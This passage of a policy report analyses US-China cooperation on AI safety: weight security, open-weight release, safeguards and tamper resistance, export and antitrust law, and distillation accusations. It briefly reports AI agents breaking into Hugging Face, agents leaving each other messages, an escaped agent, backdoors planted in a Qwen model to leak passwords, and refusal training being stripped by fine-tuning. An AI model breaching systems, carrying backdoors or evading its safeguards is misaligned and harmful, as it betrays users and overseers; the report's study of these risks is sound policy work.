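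Some knowledge about how to protect model weights is already public. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, covering 31 of the more feasible ways to steal a model. RAND thinks a company could introduce them within six to twelve months. A Chinese developer can follow the list without showing anyone its weights. Direct talks would mainly add experience, such as which controls were so inconvenient that researchers bypassed them. American developers would have some reason to help, since criminals who steal a closed Chinese model could use it against anyone. They would have much less reason if the Chinese company planned to publish the weights a month later.

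### What open release removes

Closed models have several layers of protection. If people sent one 1,000 malicious requests, refusal training might stop 900, classifiers might stop 90 of the remaining 100, and monitoring might catch half of the last 10, leaving 5. If someone downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals, it may answer all 1,000.

A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model may have to add its own controls, according to joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), but a criminal who runs the model has no reason to add any.

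Safety training is therefore the only protection the developer can send with the model, and it is weak. Tse and colleagues write that a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and that an attacker can get the safety-trained model itself to produce those examples. Users can also weaken the training by accident when they adapt a model with harmless data. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can fix its online service for everyone at once, but people who run their own copies have to choose to install the new version. Anyone can also remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated.

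The largest models are harder to misuse in this way. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, it would fill about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from retraining frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group could publish a version without refusals, which ordinary users would only have to download or find on a hosting service.

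Whether developers should publish model weights remains unsettled. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. TC260 warns that people can remove the safeguards of open models and that outsiders cannot easily audit those of closed models.

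### Safeguards that survive release

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data before training a model, so that an attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge from scratch. In recent studies that Tse and colleagues review, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile retraining far better than models whose developers added protections after training. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

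However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or that a user gives it. Researchers also don't know which texts give a model which abilities, or how to filter reliably on a large scale. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out specialist papers on dangerous viruses more easily than the ordinary programming knowledge that hackers also use. Two companies could compare how their filters are designed and how the filters affect test scores, but a list of the removed documents would help terrorists find dangerous information.

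The other main approach, tamper resistance, is meant to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training the model again. The results so far are poor. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, often only hides it. Researchers have broken some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing its internal activity. Tse and colleagues add that the usual tests can overstate how strong these defences are.

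They recommend that developers attack their own models before release. Testing a model with ordinary questions shows only the minimum it might help someone do, so a developer should also retrain it for harmful purposes, edit its weights, combine it with other models, and measure the result. For an open release, the score that matters is the altered model's. The gap between the altered and released versions' scores tends to grow as models get larger, so a developer that relies on results from its last, smaller model may be too optimistic about the next one.

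Altered copies of a model also endanger the people who use it. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When triggered, the altered model leaked a project's passwords. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users check that a file is the one the developer published. A common practice for signing models would be a good early subject for Chinese and international developers to discuss because it reveals no secrets and helps no attacker, although it would not prevent deliberate misuse by the person who downloads the model.

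A developer can also delay publishing the weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. More users then got access, including through an API, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues call for new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, the model's tools or how it releases the model. Zhipu could tell other developers what problems it found at each stage and whether the delay gave it enough time to fix them.

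Safeguards may be the subject on which Chinese and international developers have the most to teach each other. Chinese companies have more experience publishing models near the frontier. American developers have a longer tradition of technical safety research, which Sheehan describes as a relatively new field in China. Those that keep their models closed also need durable safeguards, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model, which Tse and colleagues note can also override its safeguards.

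Secrecy also does less to protect a model that anyone can download. An attacker can examine all of it and try any number of attacks unnoticed, so a safeguard that works only while its design is secret will not last long. Developers therefore lose little by sharing the design. They should be more careful about sharing new methods of attack, because they cannot recall models that are already public.

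MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration between governments. They warn Washington not to use the talks to push China away from open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. The same warning would apply to talks between developers. Zhipu's engineers might gladly discuss with their counterparts at OpenAI how to make an open release safer, but probably not if the conversation kept returning to whether Zhipu should stop releasing open models.

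Chinese and international researchers have already started discussing safeguards. Concordia AI held workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai in 2026, the second with the American research group FAR.AI. Stephen Casper of Harvard commented on the framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Zhipu. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, whose steering committee included Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. They all took part as individuals, so this was a dialogue between experts rather than companies. But the Forum is an association of American developers, and Concordia AI has worked with Zhipu, so Meserole and Tse could probably arrange a technical meeting fairly quickly if the companies wanted one.

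### The rules on each side

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety policies in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The Seoul commitments later called for frameworks of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Companies revise these policies often. Google DeepMind, for example, published its first in May 2024 and had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

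In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up risk teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) finds that the text was probably modelled on the Seoul commitments, because the two are very similar and sometimes match word for word.

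Two important differences are that the Chinese text has a clause on safety measures for open-source projects and that it lacks Seoul's red lines, the levels of risk at which a company must act. A signatory can therefore keep all its promises without deciding what would make it hold back a model. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show companies that it supported AI.

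The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, is closer to the American policies. It uses the same red and yellow lines as the laboratory's tests. For models in the yellow zone, version 2.0 recommends identity checks, limits on what users can send and receive, and oversight of deployment. A developer cannot use these measures once it has published a model's weights, so Tse and colleagues adapted the zones for open models. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights if the model would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release.

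TC260 released its framework on 14 September 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work, according to the official notice *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026). The framework covers much more than frontier risks, including false answers, biased training data and robots that injure people. It also lists other countries' export controls as a risk to AI safety, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. An American company could hardly endorse that passage, but its engineers could still exchange knowledge about the technical parts.

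The framework is guidance. It asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind those services. Zhao points out that publishing weights alone may not clearly count as offering a service. If so, it is least certain that the binding rules cover models with published weights, where the developer's own safeguards are weakest. The Carnegie Endowment thought the framework's previous version might preview future standards and possibly regulations, so this could change.

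The next table compares how these documents treat cyberattacks. The American entries use the 2025 versions in METR's list.

| Document | Threshold for cyberattacks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High" if the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; "Critical" if it can build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help | Safeguards before release at "High", and also during development at "Critical" |
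| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Internal review of the safety case before release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | No formal threshold; cyber operations are under investigation | Further tests, possibly limited access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line at early warning signs, red line at unacceptable outcomes | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red |
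| Concordia AI and Zhipu, open weights | The same lines, reached at a lower level of capability | Staged or restricted release at yellow, no release at red |
| China AI Industry Alliance | No red lines | General duty to test and manage risks |
| TC260 | Grades risk by use, level of intelligence and scale | Measures that match the grade |

Applying most of these thresholds requires judgment. OpenAI's "High" level refers to reasonably well-defended targets, so Kimi K3's success in AISI's undefended network does not show whether the model would reach it. An engineer at Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much real damage such a skill could cause. If developers from both countries applied their own thresholds to this published result, they would quickly see where they disagree, without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

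### Policy and practice

Sceptics can fairly object that written policies are weak evidence of what companies do. OpenAI had a detailed policy when its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that version's stricter security standard but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) lists the policies of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, OpenAI's as in progress and Google DeepMind's as unclear. The ratings for Anthropic and xAI are based on the companies' own survey answers.

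China has similar problems. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, cites Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, which oversaw the AI Safety Governance Framework. He said that China still needs regular professional tests of safety guardrails and of backdoors in open-source components. The main finding of a Concordia AI report in May 2026 was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

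There is also evidence on the other side. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories described how they had implemented the Chinese industry commitments, but outsiders would need to check these accounts. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence, because the company gave up some time in a market where speed matters. Chinese industry pledges can also become law. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes partly to recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020. Legal duties have also begun to shape company policies in the West. METR (2025) compiled a model framework with separate parts based on California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

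A written policy is weak evidence that a company is careful, but other developers can ask specific questions about it, such as when it last delayed a release, who made the decision and which test result prompted it. Zhipu could cite GLM-5.3 as an example. If a company could not name one, the others would have reason to doubt that its policy affects its releases. Sheehan argues that long technical conversations often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if neither side trusts the other.

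## Laws that limit what companies may share

Even with their managers' approval, engineers in China and abroad would face legal limits on comparing safeguards. American export rules can treat a technical conversation as an export, competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and Chinese law restricts what people in China may send abroad. Lawmakers wrote these rules mostly with machine tools, price-fixing and espionage in mind, so applying them to a safety test often means arguing by analogy. When it is unclear whether the law allows an exchange, company lawyers tend to advise against it.

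### How a conversation becomes an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and know-how need a licence before they leave the country. A company first has to work out whether the rules cover its information. BIS's *Part 734* applies them to everything in the United States and everything of American origin elsewhere, with some exclusions. These include published information, the results of fundamental research, patents, non-proprietary descriptions of systems and work on technical standards. Roughly speaking, information is published if the public can get it and pass it on freely. That includes a paper on a website but not slides that two companies exchange under a confidentiality agreement.

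Information also falls outside the rules if it isn't "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), gives the legal definition as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. This information can be a drawing, a formula or a spoken remark. A model's test score probably doesn't qualify, since nobody needs it to build or run anything, but unpublished instructions for getting a higher score out of the model probably do.

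The company must then determine whether sharing the information would be an export. Sending it out of the country in any manner counts. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export, also counts, but BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits this to technology and source code. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* adds that a spoken or written exchange is enough. An American engineer who explains an unpublished method to a visitor from Beijing in San Francisco has exported it to China, just as if she had emailed it there.

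Deemed exports depend on the recipient's nationality, regardless of employer. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, as exempt. OpenAI can therefore share controlled technology with a Chinese employee who has a green card, but may need a licence to share it with one on a work visa. American developers employ many foreign researchers, so they already deal with this rule among their own staff.

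Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the company is sending, where, to whom and for what use. The Commerce Control List names the sensitive items, which include technology for producing certain pathogens and for developing some kinds of hacking software. Everything else under the rules is labelled EAR99, and a company can usually send it to China without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Much of the know-how involved in testing a chatbot is probably EAR99. Hacking tests need more care because their answers may be working attacks. However, the entries on hacking software make exceptions for reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and for responding to a cyber incident.

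Developers outside the United States have more freedom. Mistral's own French test questions are not American technology. If Mistral added controlled American material, it could generally still send the result to China outside the US rules as long as that material made up no more than 25% of the result's value, though it would first have to file a report with BIS. Google DeepMind is based in London, but any tests its California staff wrote would be of American origin. Both companies would also have to follow European or British export rules.

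### When the other company is on the Entity List

The US government's Entity List names foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. It added Zhipu in January 2025, on the grounds that the company's AI research supported China's military modernisation. An American company now needs a licence to send Zhipu anything covered by the export rules, even items in the least restricted category, EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles the applications, refuses them by default. OpenAI may therefore be unable to send Zhipu an unpublished test method that it could email to another Chinese company.

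The listing doesn't forbid conversation. The rules don't cover published information, whoever receives it, so OpenAI's staff could meet Zhipu's and discuss any published paper or open-source testing program. Zhipu could also explain what it learned from the staged release of GLM-5.3, because what it tells OpenAI about its own work is not an American export. OpenAI's staff would only have to be careful about what they said in reply. But a conversation in which one side mostly listens is unlikely to last, and Chinese scholars have already said that exchanges must be reciprocal.

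Zhipu's place on the list is unfortunate for safety, since few Chinese developers have given outsiders as much to discuss. More of them could join it. In an April 2026 report, the House of Representatives' China committee urged Congress to have the Commerce Department consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. A company that signed an exchange agreement with MiniMax would need to plan for the possibility that Washington lists MiniMax, because a routine monthly email could then become a violation.

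The exclusion for standards work may let developers avoid some of these restrictions. After the US government put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers became wary of standards meetings that Huawei attended, and BIS later relaxed its rules so that they could take part. AI developers could try to use the exclusion by drafting a common test method in a standards body that intends to publish the result. A private working group that merely called itself a standards body would probably not meet the exclusion's conditions.

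### Model weights and classified tests

No entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers model weights. The Biden administration created one in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A new rule formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. An American developer still needs a licence to send unpublished weights to Zhipu, and BIS can impose new requirements by letter. This is a fairly minor obstacle to dialogue, since hardly any proposal involves OpenAI sharing a closed model's weights.

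The new rule deals mainly with chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS (2026) attributes it to the National Security Council and the Treasury Department, which also leads the official AI dialogue with China. The rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A joint safety test would normally need far fewer, so the rule is more likely to make a meeting tense than to prevent it.

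Government secrecy is a firmer barrier. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process that gives American agencies up to 30 days' access to new models before release, to test their hacking ability. The benchmark is classified, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The US nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. An employee who learns how a model did on such a test can't tell a Chinese counterpart, even if the warning would be useful. As governments test more models in secret, the best evidence about the most serious risks may become the hardest for developers to exchange.

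Companies can still share some results of secret work. Anthropic and the nuclear agency built classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Chinese companies, which are not members, would probably have to wait for a public version.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government can change these rules quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and was available to fewer customers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic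 couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking capabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a security researcher who saw the researchers' work considered it defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. Some reporting, based on a single source, suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company.

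The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds for the controls, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examine in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence by letter if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers think the second ground had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they find no precedent for applying it to all foreigners regardless of country.

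They also question whether using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said there is no export when a customer uses software on someone else's servers and receives no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The bill was still not law in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Hoefer asks whether the export in remote use would be the weights, the act of answering a prompt, or the capability itself.

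On 26 June the department let selected American organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, and also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Four days later it lifted the requirement for both models. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the final letter expressly covered deemed exports, and the restrictions had lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. The order's withdrawal probably left the court little to decide, so the government's legal theory remains largely untested.

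The legal status of cross-testing is therefore unclear. If Alibaba's engineers sent test questions to an American model through its API, the older BIS opinions suggest that the session itself would need no licence, but under the reasoning in the June letter, every answer might be an export. A careful lawyer would want BIS's view in writing before a Chinese company began testing, and even then BIS could end the test abruptly with another letter.

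The episode may also make companies less willing to discuss weaknesses. Soon after somebody reported a way around a safeguard, a competitor's best models were offline around the world. If a Chinese developer found a jailbreak in Claude and told Anthropic, Anthropic would have good reason to fix it quietly rather than tell other companies.

### Competition law

Competition law applies to rivals whether or not they are in the same country. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most exchanges of information by their effects. Sharing prices, customer lists or launch dates is risky because it helps companies avoid competing. Warning a rival that AI agents in separate tests have been leaving each other messages is much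 safer because it is unlikely to harm customers.

Agreements to slow down are the hardest to defend. If two developers promise to hold back new models for six months, their customers have less to choose from, and a safety motive may not protect the companies in court. Joint standards fall somewhere in between, because they can protect the public but could also keep smaller competitors out if they require expensive tests. Private parties can sue for three times their losses, so a company could still face claims even if the government chose not to act.

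OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver, Asianet Newsable reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was describing talks that appear to concern safety cooperation, while Amodei also wants the industry to slow down, which carries the greatest legal risk.

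Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In mid-September 2026, one unnamed person told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. That gave it a good chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, but lawmakers often drop such additions before the bill becomes law.

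The first two subjects would fit an exchange with a Chinese developer fairly well. A warning from Alibaba about an escaped agent, for example, concerns loss of control. But lawmakers who list copying by Chinese companies among the threats probably don't expect those companies to take part, and they could easily limit the exemption to American firms. The public descriptions don't make clear whether they would. Even if the exemption did cover Alibaba, it would remove only the antitrust risk, and an American company would still need an export licence wherever it needs one today.

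Antitrust law is probably the smaller problem for exchanges with China. Companies can easily defend sharing a warning about an incident or a score on an old test, and their lawyers can keep prices and launch plans off the agenda. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already written rules of this kind. An agreement between American and Chinese developers to slow down together would be harder to defend, and would probably need the backing of both governments.

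### The Chinese rules

People in China face a different set of limits, and several agencies enforce them. The most specific limits apply to software flaws. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that makes software or network equipment must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Nobody may share information about an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

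The exception would have mattered in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If a Chinese developer's agents had broken into Artifactory, the developer could have told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, but could not have told OpenAI how the flaw worked until the flaw was public. It could probably have warned OpenAI in general terms to watch its package servers, though an engineer would have to be careful not to include so much detail that the warning described the flaw. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product".

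Chinese companies have reason to take the ministry seriously. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The rules allowed that report, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. An American developer has reason to worry about telling a Chinese company of a flaw in that company's software, because the ministry will hear of it within two days and Chinese security agencies may learn of it before anyone has repaired it.

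China's data rules are vaguer. A company needs a security review by the Cyberspace Administration before it sends "important data" abroad, meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them it is or said so publicly, which makes ordinary test results easier to share. Logs of real conversations contain personal information. Companies can send small amounts of this abroad without a review, but they would do better to remove users' details first, as they should in any country.

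The law on state secrets is the most serious of these limits because its boundaries are so unclear. It covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, and the secrecy authorities decide when it is unclear whether something is secret. An engineer at a consumer app company may rarely have to think about the law, but a researcher at a state-backed laboratory, or at a company with military or police customers, would have to assume that an unpublished finding about a dangerous capability might be secret. The penalties include prison, so few people will risk breaking the law to have a useful discussion.

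China also has a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added several kinds of AI to the list, including personalised recommendation and some language technology. The controls can apply to technical cooperation as well as sales. The list doesn't obviously cover a method for testing a chatbot, but it might cover a detailed account of how a company trained its model to refuse harmful requests.

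Meeting in person can be difficult too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, say whom they had met. The Journal described this as guidance, and Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in 2026 shows that some Chinese safety experts can still travel. An engineer from a leading developer may find it easier to meet in Singapore or Geneva, or to join a video call. Wherever they meet, foreign companies should assume that the Chinese government will learn what was said, and probably that the US government will too.

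A company that wants advance permission may struggle to find an agency that can give it. According to the Asia Society analysis, the agencies in both countries that understand frontier models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise to evaluate models. In China, a single exchange could involve the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and commerce ministries and the secrecy authorities. In the United States, BIS and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, so a company should at least be able to ask them for a joint answer.

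### One biology test under both systems

Suppose an engineer at an American developer wants to send a Chinese developer 40 unpublished questions that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Chinese developer is not on the Entity List.

She clearly can't send the answers without a licence if they explain how to produce a pathogen on the Commerce Control List in detail that isn't already public. BIS would be unlikely to grant one, and her own company should not want her to apply. Sending only the questions is safer, but a question can reveal the important step by asking about it. If the questions only test general laboratory knowledge, they are probably EAR99 and she can probably send them. Sending even those questions to Zhipu requires a licence if they count as technology, and a cautious lawyer would assume they do.

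So she decides to send only the method: how many attempts the model gets, who grades the answers and how the graders settle disagreements. The method contains no biology, so an unlisted Chinese company can probably receive it without a licence. It's unclear whether Zhipu can, because testing is part of developing a product, so an unpublished way of testing a model could count as technology for developing one. Publishing the method first would remove the doubt, with little downside for her company, since a description of how to grade a test doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

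Finally, she considers sending only the score, 18 out of 40. The export rules very likely don't cover this, even for Zhipu, because the score describes her company's model and nobody could use it to build another. The score must not come from a classified test. If the model is unreleased, her lawyers may also object that the score reveals something about the company's plans, which could cause problems under competition law.

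A Chinese engineer who wanted to send the same things to an American company would clearly need a licence for the detailed answers, because China also controls the export of technology for dangerous biological agents. The rules for the rest are less certain than in the United States. The engineer could probably share general questions and the method if no state laboratory helped to write them and no agency has classified the subject. Sharing the score of a released model should cause little trouble, as Shanghai AI Laboratory has published many such scores. Sharing a high score for an unreleased model is riskier, because officials might consider it a secret that a Chinese company has built such a dangerous model.

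| What the engineer sends | From the US to an unlisted Chinese company | From the US to Zhipu | From China to a US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished answers on producing a controlled pathogen | Barred without a licence | Barred without a licence | Barred without a licence |
| Unpublished general biology questions | Probably allowed | Uncertain, probably barred without a licence | Uncertain |
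| Unpublished method | Probably allowed | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
| Published questions or method | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in practice |
| Score of a released model | Allowed | Very likely allowed | Probably allowed |
| Score of an unreleased model | Allowed under export rules, but raises competition questions | Very likely allowed under export rules, with the same competition questions | Uncertain |

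Two companies could therefore lawfully compare results on a set of old questions, as long as the questions and the method were public and the companies had already released the models. Even Zhipu could probably take part.

The legal risk would begin when someone asked why the scores differed. If the American engineer answered that her team had given the model better tools and spent three weeks improving the prompts, she would probably not break the law. If she then told Zhipu's engineer which tools and prompts her team had used, that could be an unlicensed export. The companies could reduce the risk by handling follow-up questions in writing, so that lawyers could check each answer before it went out. This would be slow, but engineers comparing results on an old test could usually wait a week for a reply.

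## Rivalry, distillation and the case for and against talking

Companies may not want an exchange even if their lawyers approve it. The most bitter dispute between American and Chinese developers in 2026 was over distillation. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of its Claude models, and three US security agencies made their own accusations. The dispute makes direct talks harder, because a developer that thinks a rival is copying its models may suspect that a request for test access, or even a question about safeguards, is meant to help with the copying.

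### How distillation works

Distillation is a standard technique in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to imitate the answers. At each step in writing text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the student gave the teacher's next word a probability of p, the training program counts an error of −ln p, which is about 4.6 when p is 1% and 0.7 when p is 50%. The program then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

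A student model can learn more from a 500-word worked solution than from a bare answer, because the solution also shows how to reach the answer. American developers therefore try to hide or summarise their models' reasoning. The teacher model can also write new exercises, or score the student's attempts so that the student learns by trial and error. Developers routinely use these methods with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

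Distillation doesn't require the teacher model's weights, because a customer can collect its answers through the API. Each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

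### Anthropic's ban and its accusations

Anthropic refuses, on national security grounds, to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, such as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a broader reason, "legal, regulatory, and security risks". If Anthropic suspects that a user is in an excluded country, it can demand proof of identity and close the account if the user provides none.

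Anthropic says Chinese developers get around the ban through proxy services, which open accounts under false names, sometimes with stolen payment cards, and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

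Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Lawfare, a website on national security law, puts the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic warned in the letter that the campaign would give Chinese companies "Mythos Preview-level" hacking capability sooner and help the Chinese military.

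Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported even larger numbers. The periods differ, so the last column below gives a rough daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
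| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also named MiniMax and the image-recognition company SenseTime but gave no totals for them. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a proxy service behind a shell company.

One accusation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. If the accusation is true, safety testers using either company's online service could not be sure whose model had answered. They could avoid this problem by testing downloaded weights.

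These figures come from a competitor that has not published the underlying records, though it says other companies saw some of the same activity. They are also hard to interpret. A coding agent may send a request at every step of a task, so a million exchanges can represent far fewer tasks. The totals also don't show how much the Chinese models gained from Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about China's AI industry as a whole. It adds that in October Anthropic reported early success with new defences that cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

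### The statement of 8 September

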